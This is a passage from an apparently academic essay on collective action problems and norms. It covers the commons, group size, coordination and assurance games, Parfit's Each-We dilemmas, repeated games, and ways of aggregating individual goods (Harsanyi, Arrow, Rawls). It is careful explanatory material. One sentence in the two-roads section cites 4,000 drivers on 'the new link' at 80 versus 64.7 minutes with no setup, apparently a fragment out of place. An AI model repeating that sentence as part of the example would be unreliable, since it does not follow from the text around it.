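Hardin's pasture also has no rules about who may use it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, whose work CORE Econ summarises, distinguished such *open-access* resources from *common property*, which belongs to a definite community that can keep outsiders away. Some of the communities she studied made rules that preserved their fisheries, forests or grazing land, while others failed. Shared resources can therefore survive, but they are often ruined when there are no effective rules. Faysse (2005) points out that users of a shared resource may both invest too little in maintaining it and draw too much from it, so irrigation systems may need rules for both maintenance and use.

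### Why large groups do worse

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) developed Hume's remark about the thousand owners of a meadow and made group size central to the subject. Suppose the common pool still returns 1.6 for every unit given, but 40 people share it instead of four. Each gets back 0.04 per unit, so someone who gives 20 loses 19.2 instead of 12. A very small group may need no norm. If every unit returned 6 in total, each of four people would get back 1.5 per unit and would give out of self-interest, while each of 40 would get back 0.15 and would not.

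Size has this effect only when people have to divide the benefit. A lighthouse can guide 40 ships as well as it guides four. If each unit in the pool paid 0.4 to every one of 40 people, a giver would still lose 12, as before, but each person would get 320 if everyone gave. In that case, a larger group makes cooperation more valuable without making free riding more tempting. Large groups may still fail to cooperate, because it is harder to see who has contributed and to do anything about those who have not.

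Olson also concluded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding, that closely knit minorities in a democracy tend to prevail over scattered majorities. A tariff might earn ten firms $1 million each and cost 20 million customers $1 each. The customers lose twice what the firms gain, but none of them will spend an afternoon campaigning to save $1, while every firm can afford a lobbyist. A group's success in getting the rules it wants is therefore poor evidence that those rules serve the common good.

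### How much is lost on two roads

The loss from uncoordinated choices matters for premise 5, because a norm is worth having only if its burdens are smaller than the waste it prevents. The loss is simplest to measure in an example that goes back to Pigou. Two roads lead to the same town. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it, so it takes an hour if everyone is on it and half an hour if half of them are.

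The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so every driver chooses it and every trip takes an hour. If half of them took the wide road instead, the average would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾ of an hour. This is the best split, because the average, *x*² + (1 − *x*), is lowest at *x* = ½. Separate choices make the average trip a third longer than it needs to be.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that on any road network where the delay on each road rises in a straight line with its traffic, separate choices can make the average travel time at most a third longer than the best possible average. With the new link, the 4,000 drivers take 80 minutes, 24% longer than the best possible average of about 64.7 minutes. But the loss can be far larger where congestion sets in suddenly. If the narrow road took *x*¹⁰ hours, staying almost clear until it was nearly full, drivers would still all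 choose it and take an hour, while the best split would bring the average down to about 17 minutes.

In the original example, a norm would do more harm than good if its tolls, policing or inconvenience outweighed the quarter of an hour it saves the average driver. The norm also has to determine who takes the wide road. Those drivers still spend an hour on the trip, so they are no better or worse off than in the equilibrium. If all the drivers take turns, everyone averages ¾ of an hour, but each driver whose turn it is to take the wide road can still save half an hour by cheating.

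### Other structures and the norms they call for

In a prisoner's dilemma, a norm has to get people to act against their individual interests. In other kinds of interdependence, a norm has to do less than this, or something different. The table gives four two-person examples.

| Structure | Example | Both make the same choice | They make different choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | Which side of the road to drive on | Both left or both right: 1 each | 0 each |
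| Assurance | Draining a shared meadow | Both work: 10 each. Both shirk: 0 each | The worker gets −10, the shirker 0 |
| Chicken | Claiming the same strip of land | Both settle for half: 50 each. Both insist: −50 each | The one who insists gets 100, the other 0 |
| Battle of the sexes | Resuming a phone call that cut out | One rule: 2 and 1. The other rule: 1 and 2 | 0 each |

In a *pure coordination* problem, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, nobody cares which option is chosen as long as everyone chooses the same one. Drivers only need to know which side others will use, so a norm only has to establish that expectation, and then nobody gains by breaking it.

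In Hume's meadow case, with the numbers used earlier, two neighbours each value the drained meadow at 20 and the effort saved by shirking at 10. Game theorists call this an *assurance* game or a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria: both work or both shirk. If a neighbour thinks the other will work with probability *p*, working brings 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) on average, so it is better than shirking when *p* is more than one half. A norm here has to make each neighbour confident that the other will work, and a sincere promise may be enough. In the contribution game, confidence alone does not help selfish players, because someone who is sure that the other three will give still gains 12 by keeping the money.

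*Chicken* is a contest in which each side wants the other to back down, but both suffer most if neither does. Suppose two neighbours claim a strip of land worth 100, and a lawsuit would leave each of them 50 worse off. If each insists half the time, they go to court in a quarter of their disputes and average 25 each. A custom that the land belongs to whoever has farmed it longer would prevent the lawsuits and need little enforcement, because a newcomer who defied it would lose 50 in court. Neighbours who were each the newcomer half the time would average 50. A norm of equal division looks fairer, but it is harder to maintain, since anyone who expects the other to settle for half can get 100 by insisting on everything.

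The *battle of the sexes* is named after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Bicchieri (1990), in *Norms of Cooperation*, gives the example of a phone call that cuts out. The two people can follow the rule that the original caller always rings back, which suits the person who received the call, or the rule that they take turns, which suits the caller. Both would rather have either rule than none, but they disagree about which. Cullity (2025), in *Notes to The Free Rider Problem*, classifies this as a collective action problem and not as a coordination problem, because the people have conflicting interests and don't just lack information. Hobbes's subjects face a more serious version, in which they all do better with a sovereign than without one but may fight over the choice because different sovereigns would favour different people.

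Cullity's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that not every failure to contribute is a prisoner's dilemma, contrary to the encyclopedia's earlier entry on free riding. Someone may prefer not to pay for a police force that millions already support, yet find it worthwhile to join a local patrol if there were no police. Suppose that joining a patrol in a village of 100 places a burden of 10 on the person who joins. Each of the first two members gives every villager a benefit of 15, and each further member gives everyone a benefit of 4. If fewer than two people have joined, the next one gains 5 by joining. Once two have joined, a third would lose 6, so the patrol stops growing even though a third member would bring the village 400 in benefits. This is a free-rider problem but not a prisoner's dilemma, because not joining is sometimes the worse choice for the individual. A norm has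 to expand a patrol that already exists, which may be easier than starting one from nothing.

### Ullmann-Margalit's three types of norm

In *The Emergence of Norms*, first published in 1977, Ullmann-Margalit (2015) matches types of norm to types of situation. Prisoner's-dilemma norms, such as those against breaking promises or evading taxes, stop people from making choices that would leave them all worse off. Coordination norms, such as driving on the left, let people know which of several workable arrangements to expect. Norms of partiality protect an unequal state of affairs from those it disadvantages, and her examples include rules of property and inheritance. These norms may help only the people who are already better off, so the argument that norms prevent mutual loss does not justify them. Whether they are just is part of the question of which norms are permissible.

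Her first two types differ in what keeps people following them. Bicchieri defines a social norm as one that people prefer to follow if others do, which makes it an equilibrium. Driving on the left fits this definition, but giving to the pool does not if people care only about their payoffs, because each would rather keep the money even when everyone else gives. A prisoner's-dilemma norm can therefore last only if something changes the game, such as a penalty, a guilty conscience or the prospect of meeting again.

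Piper (1988), in *Review of Edna Ullman-Margalit’s The Emergence of Norms*, turned this into an objection. If two people are wholly self-interested, each has reason to break an agreement to cooperate, so no norm can arise from inside their dilemma. If they already care about keeping agreements, they were never in the dilemma. In Piper's view, such a norm dissolves the problem rather than solving it. She made a similar point about coordination, where shared knowledge can solve the problem before there is a norm. Suppose two friends are cut off during a phone call, and both know that one of them has arthritic hands. The other calls back because this is the obvious thing to do, and only later does it become their rule.

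This is a good objection to the claim that these situations explain where norms come from. It is much weaker against the claim that norms would be desirable, since four contributors who end up with 32 instead of 20 have no reason to mind whether their norm solved the dilemma or changed the situation so that it was no longer a dilemma. But it does show that anyone who defends a norm by pointing to the better outcome must also explain what would make people follow the norm and what burdens that would impose.

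A prisoner's dilemma is sometimes worth preserving. Sunstein (2015), in *Where Do Norms Come From?*, credits Ullmann-Margalit with noticing that antitrust law deliberately keeps firms in one. The herders' numbers show why when applied to five firms that sell the same product, which costs them nothing to make, at a price of 120 minus the total quantity. Competing separately, the firms sell 20 units each at a price of 20 and earn 400 each. In a cartel, they would sell 12 each at a price of 60 and earn 720 each, so a norm of restraint would gain them 1,600 in total. Their customers would lose 2,400 by paying 40 more for each of the remaining 60 units. They would lose another 800 by going without 40 units that they valued at an average of 20 more than the old price. The norm that helps the herders would therefore cost the firms' customers 3,200, twice what the firms would gain.

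The people harmed may also be outside the group because they are not yet born. Cullity argues that climate change is a free-rider problem among nations, which last long enough to suffer from their own emissions. Among individuals the problem is worse, because people who are now old and rich pass most of the harm on to those who are young, poor or not yet born. The old and rich would not be better off if everyone their age had cut emissions, so mutual advantage gives them no reason to agree to a norm. The case for a norm has to rest on the harm they do to others, as it did with the factory's smoke.

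### Parents who put their own children first

People do not have to be selfish to lose out in this way, as the example of drivers taking sick children to hospital showed. Parfit described the same pattern among people who put their own children first, as ordinary morality asks. Suppose that two parents cannot communicate, and each can save either their own child from some harm or the other's child from a somewhat greater harm. Each parent's own child suffers less if that parent saves them, whatever the other parent does. But if both parents save their own child, both children suffer the greater harm, when they would have suffered only the lesser one if each parent had saved the other's child.

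In Parfit's most extreme case, two strangers each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both save their own, only two children live, but six live if both save the other's.

Situations with two parents are unusual, but Parfit thought that those with many were common. In one of his examples, poor fishermen feed their families from a declining stock of fish. Each can feed his own children slightly better by catching more, but if all do so, all their children go hungry. The contribution game works the same way if the four players are parents, the 20 is what each can spend on their own child, and the pool pays for a clinic. The parents gain nothing personally, but if each spends the 20 on their own child, the children get 20 each instead of 32.

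Parfit called these cases *Each-We Dilemmas*. They can occur whenever people have different aims and each person's success depends partly on what others do. In these cases, if each person does what best achieves their own aims, everyone achieves their aims less well than if they had all acted differently. The aims may be selfish, but they may also come from a lawyer's loyalty to a client or a government's duty to its citizens.

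Impartiality would solve the problem in the contribution game, as it would on the road, because the group gains more from each unit contributed than the giver loses. Parfit argued that moral theories which give everyone the same aims cannot produce Each-We Dilemmas. But total self-denial can leave everyone worse off. If two people each care only about the other, and each can give up 10 to make the other 6 better off, both will do so and end up 4 worse off.

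Even impartial people may need norms of coordination. If each of Hume's two neighbours expects the other to shirk, both will shirk even if they are impartial, because draining the meadow alone would cost 10 and achieve nothing. Each does what is best for the two of them given what the other does, but the meadow stays undrained. Parfit said of a similar case that a theory on which everyone should bring about the best outcome may fail to direct them towards it, though it does not direct them away from it.

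Parfit wanted people to revise their ordinary moral views so that parents would contribute to a shared good when enough others did. The number is enough once the contributors' children do better than if nobody had contributed. If *k* parents pay for the clinic, each contributor's child gets 0.4 × 20*k* = 8*k*, which is more than 20 once three parents contribute. But Parfit did not want people to be impartial in every case. Someone who could let their own child die to save three strangers' children might have to love their child less than a parent should. He thought it better on the whole that parents keep that love, even though more children would die in such cases. Contributing to a clinic or limiting a catch demands nothing like this, so a norm can require either one while parents continue to put their children first.

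### When people meet again

So far the players have met only once, or have known when they would meet for the last time. But neighbours, colleagues and trading partners usually expect to keep dealing with one another. Self-interest alone may then be enough to make them cooperate, which is a serious objection to premise 4.

Suppose that the four contributors play round after round with no known end. Each values a payoff in the next round at *d* times the same payoff now, where *d* is between 0 and 1. It may be below 1 because they are impatient, or because there may not be a next round. Each of them gives everything as long as all four have always done so, and gives nothing for ever after anyone fails to. Someone who keeps giving gets

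32 + 32*d* + 32*d*² + … = 32/(1 − *d*).

Someone who cheats gets 44 once and 20 in every later round:

44 + 20*d* + 20*d*² + … = 44 + 20*d*/(1 − *d*).

Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) shows that giving is at least as good when 32 ≥ 44(1 − *d*) + 20*d*, which means that

*d* ≥ (44 − 32)/(44 − 20) = 0.5.

A cheater gains 12 now and loses 12 in every later round, so cheating is worthwhile only if each round counts for less than half as much as the one before. For the five herders, the same reasoning gives a threshold of (1,296 − 720)/(1,296 − 400), or about 0.64.

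Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gave each player 3 points and mutual defection gave each 1, while a player who defected against a cooperator got 5 and the cooperator got 0. Anatol Rapoport's program, Tit for Tat, won against 13 others. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, and Tit for Tat won again, even though the entrants knew it had won the first. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, but it won overall because it did well with other cooperative programs and the rest could not exploit it for long.

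People also cooperate more when they expect to meet again. CORE Econ reports that 20% or more of players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played once, and about 50% when they play the same opponent repeatedly. Parfit accepted that people in an open-ended series of interactions do not face a true prisoner's dilemma, since it is no longer clear that defecting is better for them, and he therefore thought true two-person dilemmas were rare. The objection therefore succeeds for many dealings between two people who know each other well.

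The argument from repeated interaction is much weaker for large groups. With two players, Tit for Tat punishes only the one who defected, but in a group, a contributor who stops giving punishes everyone. A policy of stopping forever after a single lapse is also fragile. If each person forgets to pay one time in a hundred, a group of four will have a lapse in about 4% of rounds, while a group of a thousand will have one in practically every round and cooperation will collapse at once. The larger group could ignore occasional lapses, but then any one member could stop paying without consequence. Parfit made the general point that in a very large group, what one person does is unlikely to affect what most of the others do.

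Even in small groups, cooperation is harder to sustain when members can't easily see who cheated. If the other three contributors take two rounds to discover that someone has cheated, the cheat gets 44 twice, and the condition becomes *d*² ≥ 0.5, or *d* of at least about 0.71. If they see only the total, they may never learn who it was. The fixed groups in Fehr and Gächter's experiment saw only the total, and their contributions fell even though the same players kept meeting. This is only limited evidence against open-ended cooperation, because those players knew that the tenth round was the last. Selfish players have no reason to contribute in the last round. Knowing this, they have no reason to contribute in the round before it either, and so on back to the first.

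The deepest difficulty is that repetition makes too many outcomes possible. It is still an equilibrium for nobody ever to give, however much the players value the future, because a lone giver gets 8 instead of 20. Exploitation can be stable too. If three of the four players always give and the fourth never does, the givers get 24 each and the fourth gets 44. The givers may accept this because 24 is still more than the 20 they would each get if nobody gave. A giver who stops gets 36 for one round and then 20 in every later round, because the other givers stop too, so the three will keep giving if *d* is at least (36 − 24)/(36 − 20) = 0.75.

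According to CORE Econ, Ostrom was dissatisfied with repeated-game explanations of successful commons partly because the same theory also allowed a community to use up its resource rapidly. She also knew that people enforced sustainable use in ways that went against their material self-interest. Whether a group sustains its resource or depletes it depends on what its members expect of one another. Repeated interaction can make a good norm easier to sustain, but it doesn't guarantee that a group will escape a bad one.

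## The common good as an aggregate of individual goods

In the contribution game, a norm of giving leaves each of the four players with 32 instead of 20. Everyone gains, so the norm clearly serves their common good, and nobody has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Most real norms, like New York's toll, also make some people worse off. Under the Pareto principle, a change is for the better if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, so the principle does not settle such cases. In *Modern utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Broome calls the principle on its own "very weak and fairly useless", because few changes meet its condition.

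Even when everyone gains from having some norm, people may disagree about which one. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cass farm beside the same stream. Without a rule for sharing the water, their lives go well to degrees 9, 9 and 1, where 0 is a life with nothing good in it. They are considering three rules, which would lead to outcomes A, B and C.

| Outcome | Ann | Bob | Cass | Sum | Average | Lowest | Sum of square roots |
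|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 9.49 |
| B | 20 | 14 | 2 | 36 | 12 | 2 | 9.63 |
| C | 12 | 12 | 9 | 33 | 11 | 9 | 9.93 |

Each outcome is a Pareto improvement on having no rule, but none is a Pareto improvement on another. Ann and Bob do best in B and worst in A, while Cass does best in A and worst in B. To say which rule serves their common good, we need a way to combine their gains and losses.

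### Five ways to combine gains and losses

On an *aggregate conception*, the common good is computed from individual goods. The main rules for doing so are:

- *Sum.* Add up everyone's good. This is the rule of classical utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham, and it makes B best.
- *Average.* Divide the sum by the number of people. With the same three people in every outcome, the ranking is the same as for the sum.
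- *Weighted sum.* Multiply each person's good by a weight before adding. If Ann and Bob have a weight of 1, B is best when Cass's weight is below about 1.4, C is best when it is between 1.4 and 4, and A is best when it is above 4.
- *Priority to the worse off.* Give a benefit more value the worse off its recipient is. Adding square roots is one way to do this, since raising someone from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the total, while raising someone from 81 to 84 adds less than 0.2. This makes C best.
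- *Maximin.* Compare outcomes by how well the worst-off person does. This makes A best.

The sum and the average can rank outcomes differently when a norm affects how many people there are. If a fourth farmer with a life at 6 joined the three in A, the sum would rise from 30 to 36 and the average would fall from 10 to 9. A newcomer at 14 would raise both, though the three existing farmers would be no better off. Broome concludes that neither rule captures the utilitarian concern for making people better off, because adding people can count as an improvement by either rule even when nobody who already exists benefits.

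The table's figures measure wellbeing, not money. Broome recounts how the economists Alfred Marshall and Pigou argued that maximising the sum favours equality after all. An extra dollar does less for people the richer they are, so moving money from rich to poor should raise the total. Broome objects that this holds only if everyone benefits from money to the same degree. Suppose Ann and Bob share 100, and Ann's wellbeing is the square root of her money while Bob's is twice the square root of his. The sum is highest when Bob gets 80 and Ann 20, which gives him a wellbeing of 17.9 and her 4.5. Under maximin, Ann should get 80 and Bob 20, which gives both a wellbeing of 8.9.

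The three farmers could therefore agree on every fact, including how well each of them would live under each norm, and still disagree about which norm would be best for the group. Someone who argues for a norm because it promotes the common good has to defend both a prediction of how it would affect each person and a way of combining their individual goods.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

Utilitarians had long assumed, without much argument, that adding was the right way to combine people's goods. The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), starting from the theory of choice under risk.

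A *prospect* gives each possible outcome a probability. According to *expected utility theory*, a rational agent can compare any two prospects and ranks them consistently. Mixing both prospects with the same chance of a third does not change which one she ranks higher. However good or bad an outcome is, some change in the odds can make up for it. An agent who meets these conditions ranks prospects as if each outcome had a number, its *utility*, and she ranked prospects by their average utility, weighted by probability. If Ann's worst outcome has utility 0 and her best has utility 1, an outcome has utility 0.6 when she is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst.

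Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

- *Individual rationality.* Each person's ranking of prospects fits expected utility theory.
- *Social rationality.* The ranking of prospects as better or worse for society fits it too.
- *Pareto indifference.* If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, they are equally good for society.

It follows that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) prove this with little mathematics in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. For two people, Ann and Bob, let *W*(*a*, *b*) be the social utility when Ann's utility is *a* and Bob's is *b*, with *W*(0, 0) = 0. The proof compares two coin tosses.

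| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets *a*, Bob gets *b* | Both get 0 |
| Apart | Ann gets *a*, Bob gets 0 | Ann gets 0, Bob gets *b* |

Either way, Ann has an even chance of *a* or 0, and Bob has an even chance of *b* or 0. Both are indifferent between the tosses, so the tosses are equally good for society. Since the social ranking also fits expected utility theory, ½*W*(*a*, *b*) = ½*W*(*a*, 0) + ½*W*(0, *b*), and so

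*W*(*a*, *b*) = *W*(*a*, 0) + *W*(0, *b*).

Next, keep Bob at 0. By the definition of her utility, Ann is indifferent between *a* for certain and a probability *a* of her best outcome. Bob is unaffected, so society is indifferent too, which means that *W*(*a*, 0) = *a* × *W*(1, 0). The same reasoning for Bob gives *W*(0, *b*) = *b* × *W*(0, 1). Putting these together,

*W*(*a*, *b*) = *W*(1, 0) × *a* + *W*(0, 1) × *b*,

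which is a weighted sum.

None of the premises is about adding up the goods of different people. Expected utility theory adds across the possible results of a coin toss, and Pareto indifference turns this into adding across people. But the premises don't fix how much weight each person's good gets, and they even allow negative weights. Harsanyi noted that a further postulate would exclude negative weights, for instance that a prospect is better for society if someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the sum needs no weights if we also assume impartiality, which means that two outcomes are equally good when they differ only in who has which level of wellbeing.

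### Equality, mistaken agreement and fair chances

People who value equality in itself have a reason to reject Pareto indifference. If *a* and *b* are both 1, Ann and Bob end up equal when they win or lose together, but a toss that only one of them can win always leaves them unequal. An egalitarian will think it better that they win or lose together. Hilary Greaves mentions this as a principled ground for doubting the premise in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Harsanyi's defenders can reply that winning or losing together is no better for Ann or for Bob, since each has the same chances either way. The egalitarian has to hold that one prospect can be better than another without being better for anyone.

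Pareto principles are also less attractive when people disagree about the odds. According to Mongin and Pivato (2018), Harsanyi's result holds for risk, where the probabilities are known, but does not extend to uncertainty, where people may hold different beliefs. Suppose two neighbours can split a strip of land worth 100 evenly or go to court at a cost of 20 each, and both are 90% sure of winning. Each expects 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 20 = 70 from a lawsuit and only 50 from splitting, so both prefer to sue. But whoever wins, they will have 60 between them instead of 100. They both prefer the lawsuit only because at least one of them is overconfident, which seems a poor reason to call it better for them both.

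The economist Peter Diamond objected to social rationality in 1967. *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023) illustrates his point with two patients who need the same kidney, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. If the kidney is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the total is 1 whether a doctor gives it to the first patient or tosses a coin, whichever way the coin lands. Under expected utility theory, two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however the uncertainty turns out, so the coin toss is no better. Yet most people think it is better to give both patients a chance.

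Broome replies that we have described the outcomes in too little detail. In his theory of fairness, as *Treating Broome Fairly* explains, people with equal claims should receive equal treatment. A patient who gets no chance at the kidney suffers unfairness as well as illness. If this unfairness is a harm of 0.1, giving the kidney away without a lottery yields 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the coin toss is better by Harsanyi's own rule. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need careful description, but point out that this doesn't show how to redescribe them, or whether one can always do so without contradiction. Redescribing outcomes also risks making the theory empty, because anyone allowed to add a new harm whenever the total gives an unwelcome answer can make the theory fit any answer.

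Bradley and Stefánsson consider giving up expected utility theory for individuals too. A 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If a kidney is worth 1 and the chance is worth 0.55, then before the coin is tossed the two patients have a total of 1.1, compared with 1 if the kidney simply goes to one of them, so adding favours the lottery. They find that the best-known alternatives to expected utility theory can produce this result only with rather arbitrary assumptions, and that a theory in which people value chances for their own sake does better. The fairness objection is therefore a serious problem for Harsanyi's premises, but not for every view that adds up individual goods.

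### What the utilities measure

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection. They accepted the theorem but questioned whether it supports utilitarianism. Utilitarians want to add up wellbeing, but Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that represent how a person ranks prospects. The theorem doesn't guarantee that someone with twice the utility is twice as well off.

For the three farmers, total utility is highest in B if utility rises linearly with wellbeing. But if utility is the square root of wellbeing, total utility is highest in C, and the theorem supports giving priority to the worse off.

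Which of these is right depends on how much risk a person should accept. Someone whose utility is the square root of wellbeing would choose a life at 9 for certain over an even chance of 25 or 0, because √9 = 3 is more than ½ × √25 = 2.5. Someone who cared only about average wellbeing would gamble, since the gamble's average is 12.5. Broome argues in *General and Personal Good* that the theorem connects priority for the worse off with avoiding risk, and utilitarianism with neutrality about risk. This result matters even if Sen and Weymark are right, because nobody who accepts Harsanyi's premises and impartiality can consistently recommend both caution with a single life and indifference to how wellbeing is spread across lives.

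To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi's defenders need the further claim that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it offers more wellbeing on average. Few people would stake a good life on a coin toss that would either double its wellbeing or destroy it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest defending the claim indirectly. Harsanyi's premises and impartiality together require the same attitude to risk for everybody, and risk neutrality stands out among the candidates for its symmetry, though a symmetrical attitude isn't necessarily a reasonable one.

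Broome also suggests that wellbeing may have no definite quantity until we define one, in which case we are free to measure it by utility. Greaves compares this with asking whether one cube is twice as big as another. A cube with sides twice as long has four times the surface area and eight times the volume, and the word "big" doesn't specify which we mean. She argues that "wellbeing" was probably just as indefinite before economists had a theory of risk, so Harsanyi did not change the subject by giving it a scale. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that he and Sen ignored a feature of expected utility theory that Broome and Mathias Risse pointed out, but he does not think it answers the objection.

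Greaves is probably right that much of this dispute is about words, but choosing a definition doesn't settle which norm to adopt. Suppose the table's figures measure wellbeing by something other than utility, and the right attitude to risk is to maximize the expected square root of those figures. If we define wellbeing as utility, each person's wellbeing becomes the square root of the old figure, and C has the highest sum. We can then call ourselves utilitarians, but we still choose the norm that gives priority to those who are worse off on the old measure.

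### Arrow's theorem

Harsanyi's approach relies on numbers for how much people gain or lose. Many economists of the twentieth century distrusted such numbers, since they could observe what people chose but not how much it benefited them. They hoped to judge social arrangements from people's rankings alone. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can do this for two or more people and at least three options while meeting five conditions:

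- *Any rankings.* The rule works however people rank the options.
- *A social ordering.* It ranks all the options from best to worst, with ties allowed but no cycles.
- *Unanimity.* If everyone prefers X to Y, X ranks above Y.
- *Independence.* The social ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks those two.
- *No dictator.* There is no person whose preferences always become the social ranking, whatever the others prefer.

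Majority voting fails to give a social ordering. If Ann ranks three options X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X, and Cass ranks them Z, X, Y, then two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Awarding points avoids such cycles but violates independence. Suppose five voters each give 2 points to their favourite option and 1 to their second choice. If three rank the options X, Y, Z and two rank them Y, Z, X, then Y beats X by 7 points to 6. If the two voters then change their ranking to Y, X, Z, the result is reversed and X beats Y by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about whether X is better than Y.

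The economist James Buchanan, quoted in Levi (1982), complained that Arrow treated society as a single being with its own preferences. Buchanan saw voting and markets as ways for individuals to decide, which need not produce a consistent ranking. This is partly right, because a village only needs to choose a rule about water, not rank every possible rule. But a cycle causes trouble even for a single choice. If Ann, Bob and Cass vote on Y against Z first and then put the winner against X, X wins. If they start with X against Z, Y wins, and if they start with X against Y, Z wins. Whoever sets the order of the votes decides the result, so the result is a poor guide to the good of all three.

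Arrow's result is less surprising given how much information rankings leave out. In the table, Ann and Bob both rank the outcomes B, C, A, and Cass ranks them A, C, B. These rankings would be the same if B were (12.1, 12.1, 2) instead of (20, 14, 2), so a rule that used only rankings would have to treat the two cases alike. But moving from C to B gives Ann and Bob a combined gain of 10 with the table's B and 0.2 with the altered B, while Cass loses 7 in both cases.

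If we can compare different people's gains and losses, ranking outcomes by total wellbeing avoids Arrow's result. This method orders the outcomes without cycles whatever people's levels of wellbeing are, and it respects unanimity. How it ranks two outcomes depends only on how well people do in those two, and nobody is a dictator. Maximin also avoids the result. Its simplest form can rank two outcomes as equal when the worst-off person does equally well in both and everyone else does better in one of them, but this doesn't violate Arrow's unanimity condition, which applies only when everyone gains.

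### Comparing one person's good with another's

To use the sum, we have to compare differences, for example to tell whether Ann and Bob's combined gain of 10 from moving to B is greater than Cass's loss of 7. To use maximin, we have to compare levels to know which person is worst off. Adding square roots requires both kinds of comparison.

The farmers' original figures can be added only if a unit of wellbeing is the same amount for everyone, just as prices can be added only if they are in the same currency. Suppose instead that each farmer uses their own unit, and Cass switches to one a fifth the size. Her figures become 50, 10 and 45, and the totals become 70 for A, 44 for B and 69 for C. A now has the highest total, though nobody's life has changed.

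Such comparisons are hard to justify if a person's good consists in getting what they prefer. Ann's preferences show that she likes B better than C, but neither her preferences nor Cass's show whether B matters more to Ann than C does to Cass. Broome reports that many economists gave up utilitarianism for this reason and kept only the Pareto principle. Harsanyi tried to solve the problem with what he called extended preferences, such as preferring to live Antony's life with Antony's tastes to living Cleopatra's with hers. But two people may rank the lives differently, and we would then need a way to tell whose ranking was correct.

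In his 1955 paper, Harsanyi also made the more modest argument that if two people are alike in everything we can observe, it would be arbitrary to suppose that one gets more satisfaction than the other from the same income. He admitted that the argument is weaker for people who differ in some way, even if we have no evidence that the difference affects their satisfaction.

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that we cannot judge questions of distribution without comparing people. He proposes using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as a common unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk observe that, by this measure, a person with finer perceptions gains more from the same improvement in circumstances, which would give more sensitive people a larger claim on the village's water.

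Broome once suggested that moral judgements help to determine how different people's benefits compare, so that one person's benefit counts as larger partly because it is better to bring it about. The philosopher Jake Nebel disagrees and prefers a standard that is independent of moral judgements. The norms at issue here need such a standard. If we had to decide that B was worse than C before we could say that Cass loses more than Ann and Bob gain, adding up their gains and losses could not help us decide which was worse.

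None of this shows that comparisons are meaningless. As Greaves notes, hardly anyone doubts that $100 usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Rough comparisons like this are often enough to judge a norm. If we move from C to B, Cass loses 7 and the others gain 10, so if her loss could be 50% larger than we think, we can't tell which is better. But a rule that saved her life and left Ann's field slightly drier would be better on any plausible comparison.

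### The separateness of persons

John Rawls accepted that we can weigh gains against losses within one life but denied that we can do the same across lives. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he complained that utilitarians extend to society a principle of choice that makes sense for one person, and so overlook the fact that people are separate. If 20, 14 and 2 were three decades of Ann's life, she might reasonably prefer them to three decades at 10, because the good years would make up for the bad one. But if the 2 is Cass's whole life, Ann's 20 does nothing to compensate Cass.

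A utilitarian can reply that almost any rule allows uncompensated losses. Moving from C to A raises Cass from 9 to 10 and lowers Ann and Bob from 12 to 10 without compensation. By maximin, this would be an improvement even if a million people dropped from 12 to 10 so that Cass could gain 1. If nobody could ever lose without compensation, we would be left with the Pareto principle and could not justify a tax, a toll or a ban on smoke. Someone loses in each of these cases, and adding up individual goods at least counts every loss in full.

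Harsanyi's theorem also lets utilitarians add up individual goods without first treating society as one large person, because its premises concern what each individual would choose and what follows when all of them are indifferent. Harsanyi had argued in 1953 that the best society is the one a rational person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in it. In the farmers' case, the average is 10 in A, 12 in B and 11 in C, so someone who wanted the highest average would choose B. Rawls also had people choose without knowing who they would be, but he thought they should protect themselves against the worst result, which favours A. However, he applied his principle to income, opportunities and other all-purpose goods, not directly to wellbeing.

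These replies show that separateness doesn't rule out trade-offs, but adding up individual goods can still have troubling results. If 1,000 people each gained 0.01 from a norm that cost Cass 9, the total would rise by 1, although no one would gain enough to notice and Cass's life would be ruined. Giving priority to the worse off makes such results rarer, but with enough people the small gains still outweigh her loss. Anyone who thinks that no number of tiny benefits could justify ruining Cass's life has to either give up adding in such cases or limit it with rights that protect individuals even when violating those rights would raise the total.

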